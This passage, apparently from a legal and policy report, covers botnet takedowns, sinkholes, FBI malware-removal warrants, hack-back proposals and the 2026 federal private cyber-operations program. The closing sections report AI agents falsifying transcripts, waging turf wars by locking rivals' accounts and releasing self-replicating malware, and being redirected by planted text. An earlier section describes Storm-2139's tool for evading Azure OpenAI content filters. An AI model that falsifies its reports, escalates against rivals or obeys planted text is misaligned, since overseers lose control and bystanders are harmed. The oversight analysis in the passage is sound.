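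The company then asks for a preliminary injunction. *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025) shows what it has to prove. Google sued the unknown operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a network of infected machines under someone else's control) of more than ten million devices. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that Google would probably win, that without an injunction it would suffer harm that money could not repair, that the balance of hardships favored Google, and that an injunction would serve the public. The harm was irreparable partly because the operators were unlikely to pay any damages. Most anonymous criminals are also unlikely to pay, so the outcome depends largely on the plaintiff's technical evidence.

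A defendant normally gets to answer before a judge rules against him, but a botnet operator who learned of the case could move his servers within minutes. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(b) lets a judge issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the defendant if sworn facts show that immediate, irreparable injury would occur before the defendant could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. Google got its order on May 30, 2025, and the court later extended it to June 27.

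Google could then serve the injunction on the companies that hosted or supported the listed domains. These companies were asked to block traffic to and from the domains, disable the associated servers, preserve records that might identify the operators, and say nothing to the operators until this work was finished. They were also asked to move any unrelated content to new domains and tell its owners. Google could notify the defendants by email and on a website, because nobody knew where they lived.

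The court stage can be fast. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), its public notice to the defendants, lists a complaint filed on June 10, a restraining order on June 11 and a preliminary injunction on July 7. The defendants had 21 days after being served to respond, or they risked losing by default. The investigation before a suit often takes much longer, although Microsoft says AI tools helped it find the connection between Amadey and StealC in minutes instead of hours or days.

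### What a sinkhole does

Once a court transfers a domain to the plaintiff, the company that manages the domain changes the record that tells computers which server to contact. Infected machines looking for the attacker's server then reach a sinkhole, a server that the plaintiff controls. The sinkhole records their internet addresses but sends them no commands, and the plaintiff can ask internet providers to warn the machines' owners. In May 2025, Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains used by Lumma, a program that steals passwords, and redirected more than 1,300 of them to Microsoft's sinkholes.

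The malware remains on the machine, and its operator can regain control if the malware reaches any server he still runs. Some malware calculates new domain names from a formula, so its operator can register one of them after losing the rest. Investigators who work out the formula can register or block those domains first. In 2020, Microsoft predicted and blocked more than six million domains that the Necurs botnet might have used. Seizing domains doesn't help against malware that connects to a fixed IP address, so the hosting company has to disconnect the server.

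Plaintiffs also have to check what the malware does when it loses contact with its domains, because a botnet's designer could set a trap like Shai-Hulud's for anyone who seizes them.

If a court gave a plaintiff control of the web address to which the manufacturer's hijacked purchasing agent was sending supplier files, the agent might send its next batch to the plaintiff. The plaintiff could record the connection but refuse the files.

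### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen AI access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate forbidden images through the Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The images included sexual pictures of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. Some members built the tools, others sold them, and the buyers made the images.

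Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two tools. One, de3u, gave customers a simple page for requesting images and tried to stop Microsoft's system from rewriting their requests. It also reported when Microsoft's filters rejected a request, which helped the group learn how to get around them. The other was a relay that passed requests carrying stolen keys to Microsoft and returned the images, while the keys' rightful owners paid for the computing.

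Microsoft canceled and replaced the stolen keys, which it says ended their use in September. But the tools would have worked with any new keys the group stole. On December 19, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

Besides the CFAA, RICO and trespass, Microsoft relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical controls on copyrighted works, including software. As an alternative to its actual damages, it asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Microsoft also made a trademark claim. Azure had marked each image with hidden data naming Microsoft as its source, and Microsoft argued that distributing the images would falsely associate the company with them.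 The argument is awkward because Microsoft's service had in fact produced the images.

The defendants appeared to be scattered across several countries, so Microsoft also had to explain why a Virginia court had power over them. It pointed out that the group used one .org domain and one .net domain, and that the organizations managing all such domains are in Reston, Virginia. The group's relay had also saved images on an Amazon computer in the state. The domain organizations have to obey an American court even if the defendants ignore it. An attacker can make it harder to establish jurisdiction and enforce an order by choosing a domain managed in a country that doesn't cooperate.

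The court granted a restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), dates its report of the seizure January 10, 2025. When the court unsealed the filings that month, members of the group began guessing at the defendants' identities and blaming each other. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reproduces emails sent to Microsoft's lawyers, including some from suspected members accusing others. Some members also posted the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs online.

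On February 27, 2025, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Its claims against them were allegations in a civil suit, not findings of guilt. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. For the same reason, it dropped its civil claims against the Illinois defendant but kept the right to sue later. Microsoft also said it was preparing criminal referrals.

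Microsoft called the group's reaction evidence of a "powerful deterrent impact". The quarrels show that the suit alarmed the group, but not that the trade in stolen AI access shrank. Microsoft later said in its case list that the seizure had cut off the group's revenue, but gave no figures. In 2026, other attackers were still using stolen keys. Replacing the keys probably did more to protect the customers who had lost them. The lawsuit mainly helped Microsoft identify the defendants. Within ten weeks, it had gone from ten unnamed defendants to four names and several probable locations.

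Revocation alone is sometimes not enough. In May 2026 Microsoft sued a group it calls Fox Tempest, which had opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts to get certificates that made malware look like trustworthy software. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates the previous October, but the group continued. According to internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*, the judge cited this failure in granting an injunction that directed the domain registrar GoDaddy and the hosting company Cloudzy to keep a domain out of the group's control.

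### RaccoonO365, IPIDEA and Google's disruption unit

RaccoonO365 sold kits for imitating Microsoft's emails and login pages, and later added an AI service to help customers run larger campaigns. Starting in July 2024, its customers stole at least 5,000 Microsoft passwords in 94 countries. In September 2025, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health care organizations share security information, got a New York court order to seize 338 domains. Cloudflare helped dismantle the infrastructure behind them.

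Raghavan and colleagues recount that Microsoft's investigators had also communicated with the service's leader and traced his cryptocurrency payments, which revealed his identity. Microsoft referred him to law enforcement, and arrests in Nigeria followed that December. The arrests made it harder for the service's operators to start again after the seizure had stopped the existing kits from working.

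Google's action against IPIDEA in January 2026 was much larger. IPIDEA was a residential proxy network, which sends its customers' traffic through other people's phones, televisions and home computers. Attacks sent this way look like ordinary household traffic, so blocking foreign addresses or known data centers doesn't help. Google counted more than 550 hacking groups using IPIDEA in one week that month, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* reports that the network sold access under 13 brands.

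Google obtained court orders against domains that IPIDEA used to run its network and to advertise. Lawfare reports that Google also identified more than 600 Android apps and 3,000 Windows programs that appeared to connect to the network, and shared its analysis with other companies. Google removed hundreds of the apps from Android under its own rules, but it needed the court to take domains that other companies managed.

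In March 2026 Google formally launched the disruption unit behind this work. Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, said the unit would not hack back, according to Washington Technology's *Google launches threat disruption unit, stops short of calling it ‘offensive’* (2026). A permanent unit can keep investigators and lawyers on a case after the first seizure. Most companies can't afford one, and few can see as much of the internet as Google or Microsoft. The parts distributor would probably have to persuade one of them, or the police, that the server attacking it was part of a larger operation.

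### How quickly attackers rebuild

The best measurements come from Lumen, a telecommunications company that monitors traffic across its network and helps with takedowns. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites* reports that IPIDEA recovered within hours, though it lost many of its sales sites and about a third of its traffic, and for months had 25 percent fewer infected devices. Its operators were testing new servers by late March and had moved their devices to them by mid-May. In early July, the network was larger than it had been before the takedown a little over five months earlier.

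IPIDEA could recover so fast because proxy companies sell each other access to their devices. A company that loses its own botnet can rent from a competitor while it rebuilds. Lumen saw this after other takedowns too.

| Service | What happened to its own botnet | What happened to its sales |
|---|---|---|
| NSOCKS, disrupted in 2024 | Struggled for six months, but was later running again | Continued with addresses from other networks, some of which it warned might be of "worse quality" |
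| IPIDEA, disrupted in January 2026 | Lost a quarter of its devices for months, then outgrew its old size | Recovered within hours with less traffic and fewer sales sites |
| ASOCKS, disrupted by Dutch police | Went down and had not been rebuilt when Lumen reported | Continued with almost no interruption |

A takedown can also hurt networks it didn't target. Popa, another botnet, shrank by about 15 percent when Google acted against IPIDEA and never fully recovered. But about a month later, the operators of a third network, G3Proxy, moved most of their control servers from the United States to China, apparently to avoid a similar takedown. An American court order would be far less useful against servers there.

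Lumen sells protection against these botnets, so it has a commercial reason to describe them as resilient. But its findings also reflect poorly on takedowns it took part in, and Google reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026, Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, the proxy service that used Popa. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that this took millions of devices away from NetNut, but says that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors. Google therefore wants to target several connected networks together.

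Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* reports, less encouragingly, that 78.8 percent of NetNut's most recent addresses reappeared on other proxy networks within 14 days. Layer3 Intel estimates that the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses from the market as a whole, beyond normal turnover. Some of the addresses that reappeared may already have been on those other networks, since a single device often carries several companies' proxy software. Either way, an attacker could still rent many of the same household connections from another provider.

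A takedown may last longer when the attackers' service depends on the plaintiff's own systems. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold many of them to other criminals. The group violated a first injunction, and Microsoft obtained another in July 2024, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024). Microsoft says its actions reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent, but its case list gives no time period. Microsoft could also improve its own sign-up checks while the court seized the group's websites, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to the injunctions.

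Critics call such takedowns "whack-a-mole". Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that they raise criminals' costs even when the criminals return, and that some, such as one against the Rustock botnet, have been permanent. The IPIDEA figures support their first point. Losing a quarter of its devices for months hurt IPIDEA but did not put it out of business.

Some courts appoint a monitor who can approve action against new domains, so the plaintiff doesn't need to file another lawsuit each time the attacker moves. In a case against a Chinese espionage group, the monitor served from December 2021 to June 2025.

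Even a fast court is too slow to stop many attacks by AI agents. The purchasing agent might guess the distributor's passwords for only twenty minutes, but Microsoft sued Storm-2139 almost five months after discovering the stolen keys. A civil takedown makes more sense against a service that supplies many attackers for months, such as a proxy network or a shop for stolen AI keys, than against the agent in a single attack.

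### Defendants who never appear

The legal scholars Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti argued in 2021 that courts should stop approving such takedowns. A preliminary injunction is supposed to protect both sides until the court decides the case, but in botnet cases it often gives plaintiffs most of what they want at the start. The defendants rarely come to court, so usually nobody challenges the plaintiff's experts. Lubin and Marinotti doubted that judges could assess the technical evidence on their own, and preferred an international system for dealing with botnets.

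Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that judges already decide patent cases that are just as technical, and that judges question witnesses and require sworn evidence before granting these injunctions. Microsoft also spends months trying to identify and contact the defendants, in their own languages when those are known. If the defendants still don't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, as it can against anyone who ignores a lawsuit. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey also argue that victims cannot wait years for governments to build an international system.

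A criminal shouldn't be able to block a lawsuit by hiding. But his absence is weak evidence that the plaintiff has listed the right servers, because even a defendant with a good objection might stay away to avoid arrest. Patent cases are a poor comparison because they usually have an opponent who pays experts to find mistakes. A judge could appoint an independent expert to check the list before signing the order.

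The two sides also disagree about bonds, the money a plaintiff puts up to compensate anyone the court wrongly restrains. Lubin and Marinotti called the amounts "absurdly low". Hogan-Burney and Ramsey consider $50,000 to $250,000 enough for infrastructure that only criminals use. Whether those amounts are enough therefore depends on the plaintiff being right about who uses the infrastructure. In 2014 Microsoft took domains from the company behind No-IP without notifying it first and cut off innocent customers, as EFF complained at the time.

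### FBI warrants to remove malware

A sinkhole leaves the malware on victims' machines, but the FBI can get a warrant to disable or delete it. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts. Before that, judges could generally authorize searches only within their own district, which was impractical for a botnet spread across the country. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, but can do so after the search.

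In April 2021, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted backdoors from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program. Agents left the owners to repair the flaw through which the hackers had entered and to remove any other malware. In January 2025, the department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a spying program it linked to the Chinese state, from about 4,200 American computers. Agents sent the program its own built-in command to delete itself.

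The owners of these machines hadn't consented, and a private company that sent the same command would risk breaking the CFAA. The FBI relies on the warrant and on the Act's exemption for lawfully authorized investigations. Supporters can argue that many owners will never learn that their router or server is infected, so it will keep attacking others. But the government is changing private property without asking, and a faulty command could disable a machine that someone needs. An American warrant also doesn't give the FBI authority under foreign law to alter machines abroad.

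The attackers may also resist. Flax Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group that used a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other devices around the world. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had taken control of the botnet's infrastructure and sent commands to disable the malware. During the operation, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic. According to Raghavan and colleagues, they gave up only when they realized they were attacking the FBI. A private company could not count on attackers giving up for the same reason. Its staff may also become targets, as Microsoft's lawyers did when their personal details were published after they had only filed a lawsuit.

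## Breaking into attackers' systems, with and without government authority

A court order does little against a server whose host can ignore it, such as the servers that G3Proxy's operators moved to China. A victim who wants such a server disabled has to break into it, which the CFAA forbids, or find someone with the authority to break in. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that directs the government to let selected companies carry out such break-ins under federal control but gives victims no right to act alone.

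### The case for letting victims hack back

US policy has long reserved offensive cyber operations for the government, though Seymour and Wales noted in *Partners or Provocateurs?* (2025) that officials were reconsidering this. To show what frustrates companies, Raghavan and colleagues describe an email company whose security team has mapped the servers of a gang that poses as the company to steal users' data and spread ransomware. The team can block the gang's messages and report the servers, but it can't switch the servers off.

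Supporters of hack-back doubt that the government will do it either. Uren (2026) explains in *Trump's Private Hacker Memo Is the Right Idea* that the FBI can tackle only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency concentrates on foreign intelligence and the military's Cyber Command on war. He thinks this leaves hundreds of criminal groups that nobody is disrupting. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*.

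Congress could pay for more investigators instead. Lawfare reports that the administration obtained $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while cutting roughly $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defense, so the shortage is partly a choice. Some of the losses also come from scams in which victims send the money themselves, and disabling a server would prevent only some of those scams. Still, training investigators takes years, and large technology companies already employ people who can do the work.

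A second argument is speed, because the victim is often the first to see an attack, and the attacker may have changed servers by the time an official reads the complaint. But the victim can usually block an attack faster than break into the machine behind it. The thieves who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes, so a hack-back would probably have come too late to stop them. Speed matters more for protecting the next victim, if the defender can disable a server that the attacker would otherwise keep using.

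Supporters also hope that hacking back would deter attackers, many of whom live in countries that won't extradite them. Little evidence supports this. IPIDEA's proxy network recovered within hours of Google's action against it, and an attacker who runs agents on stolen machines loses even less when a defender wrecks one of those machines. Seizing attackers' money might deter them more. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests starting with a pilot program, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency wallets.

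### Objections and replies

Critics fear that companies would hit the wrong target. The parts distributor, seeing only an internet address, might break into the manufacturer's rented machine and damage another victim's property. Supporters answer that the law could require good evidence before a company acts. But the distributor can't get that evidence quickly without records from the manufacturer and the model provider, and if it waits for them, it loses much of the speed that was supposed to justify hacking back.

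A company that hacks back could also spoil an investigation. Police sometimes leave a criminal server running to watch who uses it, and an intelligence agency may have broken into the same server. A victim who wipes the server destroys evidence and warns the gang. A government office that knows about all these operations could prevent this if companies had to ask it first. The objection is therefore strong against unrestricted hack-back but much weaker against a licensing system.

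People disagree more about escalation. *Private Sector Hackers*, an advisory from the law firm Steptoe, warns that poorly monitored operations could escalate the campaigns that hostile governments run together with criminals. Uren thinks such fears are overblown. He points out that even WannaCry and NotPetya, the most damaging worms so far, caused no significant problems for the governments behind them, and he doubts that any government will complain when someone hacks its criminals. The victims of state attacks in his examples were restrained, but we can't infer from that how Russia would react if an American company disabled a gang that sometimes worked for Russian intelligence.

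The gangs themselves may retaliate. CSIS reports that companies worry about revenge against their staff, particularly by drug cartels, which the administration counts as transnational criminal organizations. Uren thinks good operational security can protect the people involved from foreign governments. Such security may be enough for a specialist firm whose employees work anonymously, but it would be much harder for a well-known bank to maintain.

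Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, opposes operations by private firms even when a government authorizes them. Citizen Lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026) summarizes his argument that they would complicate oversight, create counterintelligence risks and empower a corrupt industry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *To Hack Back or Not Hack Back* urges governments to consider the precedent they would set. If the US government may license a company to break into servers in China, the Chinese government can do the same for servers in the United States, and each can describe its targets as criminals.

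### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Congress has considered letting victims act for themselves. Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. The bill would have given a company a defense to criminal hacking charges under the CFAA if its conduct was an "active cyber defense measure".

The defense let victims of a persistent unauthorized intrusion enter the attacker's computer without permission to identify him, disrupt his continuing attack on their own networks, or watch him to develop better defenses. They could not destroy other people's information there, although the bill's wording left room for them to delete their own stolen files. The defense also excluded measures that recklessly caused injury or serious financial loss, threatened public health or safety, or affected certain government computers. A separate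 provision protected the use of beacons.

The bill required the company to notify the FBI and wait for an acknowledgment before acting. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the company's plans for preserving evidence and avoiding damage to other people's machines. An acknowledgment wasn't an approval, though the bill also set up a voluntary program in which the FBI would review plans in advance. The exemptions would have expired after two years, and Americans harmed by a measure could still have sued.

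The bill's rules on "intermediary computers" would have mattered most for hijacked agents. An intermediary computer was one that an attacker used to launch or hide an attack but did not own or primarily control. A defender could do limited reconnaissance on it but could not intentionally gain remote access. The manufacturer's rented machine fits this description, so the distributor would have had no defense for breaking into it. The distributor might not have qualified as a defender at all, because the bill required a persistent intrusion, and twenty minutes of failed password guesses would be hard to call one.

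The manufacturer would have had a better claim, because the attacker had copied its files. But it could lawfully enter the server that received them only if the server belonged to the attacker rather than to another victim, and it might not have been able to find out which without entering. Attackers routinely hide their activity by using other people's systems, which makes a rule that depends on ownership difficult to follow.

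Neither version of the bill got out of committee. Either would have left state and foreign law in place. The bill's findings stated that defenders should be extremely careful not to break the laws of other countries.

### Letters of marque

In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced a bill that went much further, the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. It relies on Congress's constitutional power to grant letters of marque and reprisal, which once allowed private shipowners to capture enemy vessels and profit from selling them.

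The bill would let the president commission private individuals and companies to use all reasonably necessary means to seize the people and property of foreign cybercriminal enterprises outside the United States. The president would decide which enterprises were responsible for acts of aggression against the country and how large a bond each private operator had to post. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act covered only victims defending their own networks and didn't allow anyone to seize criminals.

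The history of privateering supports Schweikert's bill, which Congress has not passed, less than its supporters suggest. Privateers normally had to take a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether it was a lawful prize, but the bill creates no similar court to decide who owns a seized cryptocurrency wallet. Most maritime powers also gave up privateering under the Paris Declaration of 1856. The United States never joined, but a company with a letter of marque could still face prosecution in countries that did.

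### Who may join the 2026 program, and who approves an operation

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a contracting program. It assigns the program to the National Coordination Center, an existing federal body for fighting transnational crime, under two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

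Only private American companies that pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments may join. The directors set the minimum standards, which must cover technical skill, secure facilities, staff vetting, reliability and "proven performance of cyber operations". Few companies can have gained that experience lawfully without working for a government. The memorandum requires criteria that both large companies and small specialists can meet. However, Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect most participants to be defense and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialize in offensive work.

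An operation starts with information about a target. A participating company may get it under a commercial agreement with another business, such as a victim, or from a federal, state, local, tribal or territorial agency. Uren thinks this list of agencies is too broad and should include only those that deal with scams or cybercrime. The company then prepares a proposal for the Center. Officials check whether the operation would interfere with the work of law enforcement, the military, diplomats or intelligence agencies. The two directors have to coordinate, review every proposal and give the company written approval and direction before it acts.

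In the purchasing-agent case, the distributor could give its logs to a participating company, which could propose an operation against the server that received the supplier file. The distributor would then have to wait for a decision, and the published text sets no deadline for one. The agent might stop guessing passwords before the company finished writing its proposal. The program is better suited to a scam network that operates for months.

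### Surveillance, effects and barred outcomes

The directors can approve two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information, such as the list of files on the attacker's server. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data, for example by deleting the stolen files or making the server unusable.

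Surveillance may include manipulation or temporary disruption that the company needs to get in or stay hidden, as long as the company does not intend to cause physical effects or affect the infrastructure's usability. Because the limit concerns intent, accidentally crashing a server may still fall within an approved surveillance operation.

The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum doesn't specify whether a more senior official could approve such an operation. The restriction also covers only likely outcomes. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a criminal's server also ran a clinic's appointment system, the directors could conclude that serious injury was unlikely and approve the operation. The restriction doesn't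 cover purely financial harm to an innocent business, however large.

### The presumption that a group is not state-run

The program targets foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists ransomware, phishing, economic espionage and sextortion among the crimes this could cover. The program excludes groups that are part of a foreign state's institutions or whose activities are entirely directed by a foreign state. Officials must assume a group has no such tie "unless clear intelligence exists establishing such connection".

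CSIS says the memorandum expressly forbids operations against state-associated groups, but the prohibition in the text is narrower. A gang that mostly steals for itself and occasionally does jobs for Russian intelligence is associated with the state but not wholly operated by it, so it is an eligible target even if its work for the state is well documented.

This choice makes the program more useful, because a rule excluding every group with government ties would leave out many of the worst offenders. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*, reports that criminals in Russia are hard to distinguish from the government. CSIS adds that some North Korean state hackers steal money to evade sanctions, while some Chinese ones commit crimes on the side. It estimates that determining a group's government ties could take months. The presumption lets the directors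 act before that work is finished, at the risk that a company will break into a foreign intelligence service's system by mistake.

The definition may also miss some attackers who use AI. It covers a "foreign group", but one person can now run a campaign that once needed a team. The activist who attacked European political parties with stolen AI keys apparently did so alone. If someone like him attacked American targets, a lawyer could argue that one man and his agents are not a group.

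### Stopping when an operation strays

A participating company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop, carry out "minimization procedures" and immediately notify the Center, which tells the Justice Department. In surveillance law, minimization usually means limiting what an agency keeps and shares about people it wasn't supposed to target. The memorandum's three examples of exceeding the limits are unintentionally targeting an American, a system in the United States, or a system under an American's control. A company that followed the hijacked purchasing agent back to the manufacturer's rented machine would have to stop there.

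All three examples protect Americans. A company that strayed into the systems of a hospital in Frankfurt would also have to stop if its approval didn't cover them, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the hospital.

The departments may require each company to keep at least $1 million in a bond or in escrow, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) treats the bond as mandatory, but the text leaves the decision to the departments. The text does not guarantee any of the money to people the company harms. $1 million is a small sum for a large contractor, so the threat of losing future government work may influence its behavior more.

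### Why victims still can't act alone

The memorandum leaves the CFAA unchanged and gives an ordinary victim no new powers, although news coverage often calls the program "hack-back". Participating companies may continue any defensive work that was already lawful. They can break into a system only on the government's behalf, in an operation that the directors have approved. A participating company that is attacked must go through the same process before it breaks into the attacker's server.

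A victim also takes a risk by sharing information. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum gives no legal protection to businesses that share threat information with participating companies. While CISA 2015 is in force, it may protect businesses that follow its rules. Cooley advises businesses to find out, before sharing, how their data and name could end up in a federally authorized operation.

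### Whether section 1030(f) covers contractors

The program's legality depends largely on section 1030(f) of the CFAA, which exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity "of a law enforcement agency". The memorandum describes the program in very similar words. Cooper and Chertoff report that no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects a private company doing such work for the government.

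The government can argue that the exemption protects an activity, not only the people who carry it out. Agencies routinely act through contractors, and under the memorandum an agency approves and supervises each operation. But section 1030(f) mentions agencies and not people acting for them, and Congress has written broader exemptions elsewhere, such as the one in the federal Wiretap Act for a "person acting under color of law". A court might also hold that two officials' signatures aren't enough to make an operation "lawfully authorized", especially if similar law enforcement operations have usually had a judge's permission.

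The memorandum does not promise immunity from federal prosecution, although Crowell's *License to Hack?* (2026), a law firm's advisory, reads it as purporting to provide it. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for an operation it approved, and the company could argue in its defense that it relied on the government's approval. But the usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so prosecutors appointed by a later administration could still consider charges over the operation.

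### Civil suits and foreign prosecution

Even if the exemption prevents prosecution, Cooley considers it unclear whether someone harmed by an operation could still sue the company under the CFAA. It thinks the company might have to argue about the exemption's scope in court. The memorandum includes no offer to pay the company's legal costs or any damages.

A participating company could also be sued or prosecuted under state law. Courts have sometimes protected contractors from state tort claims when they did what the federal government told them to do. According to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court made clear in *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026) that this protection doesn't extend to conduct the government had not specifically ordered or authorized. The company would therefore want detailed written instructions. Under *In re Neagle* (1890), a state generally can't punish a federal officer for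 carrying out his duties, but it is uncertain whether a private contractor gets the same immunity from prosecution.

Foreign courts don't have to accept any of these defenses. An American contract doesn't exempt a company from Germany's hacking law, and its engineers could face charges when they travel. The government might protect them by asking the host country for consent before an operation, as police often do in joint takedowns. The memorandum requires compliance with US international obligations but does not expressly require that consent.

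A successful operation can also cause legal trouble. Crowell warns that if an operation leads to a criminal trial in the United States, the defendant's lawyers may demand the company's code and question its staff in court. Prosecutors might have to choose between revealing a valuable hacking tool and dropping the case. CSIS wants Congress to give participants blanket legal protection at first and reconsider after a year. That would attract companies, but it could leave people harmed by the earliest and least tested operations without compensation unless Congress also created a fund for them.

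### The missed deadline of October 2026

The directors had until October 11, 2026, to establish the program's operating procedures. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still working to staff the program's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect participating companies. The government has not publicly announced that the procedures are complete. Some of them may never become public because they must follow a classified annex to the memorandum.

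Payment is hard to arrange. Cooper and Chertoff explain that federal law generally stops agencies from accepting volunteers' services, so companies can't offer to help for free. Uren wonders who will pay, since a company asked to put up $1 million will presumably expect a good profit. If the money came from victims, participants would have a reason to chase the criminals who robbed large corporations before those who robbed pensioners.

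The directors must also report on the program to the president's homeland security adviser, Stephen Miller, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, within 180 days, by February 8, 2027. Uren supports the program but wants wider reporting on what it achieves and how the government funds it.

### AI agents in authorized operations

The memorandum never mentions AI. It tells the Center to use "automation" to streamline parts of the program, which could mean software for sorting proposals. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the text doesn't rule out operations by AI agents, and says the administration is probably open to them. The article cites the Pentagon's agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make AI models and other tools available on classified systems. It also reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos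 model for offensive operations.

AI agents would undermine the program's main safeguard, which is that two officials approve each operation in writing. The officials can approve a plan, but an agent chooses most of its steps after it starts. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the July break-in. A person who spent 15 seconds checking each one would need about 73 hours. The officials would therefore have to approve limits instead of individual steps, and rely on the company to enforce them.

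The duty to stop has a similar weakness, because it begins when a company "discovers" that it has strayed. A company that watches its agents closely will discover and have to report more violations than one that rarely checks. The procedures could correct this by requiring constant monitoring.

Just Security proposes eight guardrails:

1. The government would test each system on realistic copies of computer networks before using it.
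2. Senior officials would certify that the system was fit for the work, political leaders would certify that using it was appropriate, and congressional committees would learn of each decision and the reasons for it.
3. Monitoring would run in real time during testing and use.
4. Trained operators would be able to restrict a system or shut it down.
5. Detailed logs would be impossible to alter.
6. AI systems would have a narrower set of targets than the program as a whole, limited to cases where the benefit clearly outweighed the risk.
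7. Companies would face stronger penalties for negligence, recklessness or breach of contract when they used AI.
8. The Center would tell Congress when an AI operation exceeded its limits, and tell the public as much as possible.

Tamper-proof logs and a working way to shut agents down are probably the most urgent safeguards, since OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts. Testing is necessary but can go wrong, as it did in the Hugging Face case. A copied network also can't include everything an agent might encounter on a criminal's server.

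A criminal can also plant text on that server, and an agent that breaks in is as vulnerable to it as the attacking agents that Mantis trapped. The criminal, who has no reason to worry about whether this is legal, could use the text to make the agent treat a bystander's computer as part of the approved target.

Agents from different companies might also fight each other. Uren's newsletter reports Anthropic's finding that agents given the same task consistently started turf wars, locking rivals' accounts and releasing self-replicating malware. Two companies with approval to disable the same gang could each mistake the other's agent for the gang's. The memorandum requires government agencies to coordinate their operations, but coordinating in advance may not prevent a clash that is over within minutes.

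### Liability when a defensive agent crosses a network boundary

Companies outside the program will also use agents for defense, and some of those agents may pursue an attacker. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) suggests that governments approve narrow, reversible measures in advance, such as revoking access or suspending an agent on a system the company controls. A defensive agent could take these steps almost instantly, but it would need specific government authorization to enter an adversary's or another country's infrastructure. Engineers can enforce that rule by giving the agent credentials and network connections that work only on its owner's systems. This is safer than a written instruction, which the agent might misread.

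Several people could be responsible if the agent crosses the boundary anyway.

| What the agent does | Who would probably face a claim | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own agent follows an intruder into another firm's server | The company that deployed the agent | Whether anyone intended the entry, or whether the company was careless in setting its limits |
| A participating company's agent does what the directors approved, but harms a bystander | The participating company | Whether the government's approval protects the company |
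| A participating company's agent attacks a server outside the approval | The participating company, with a much weaker defense | Whether the approval was clear enough to show that the agent exceeded it |
| A criminal's planted text redirects the agent | The criminal, if anyone can find him, and the company | Whether the company should have expected the planted text and guarded against it |

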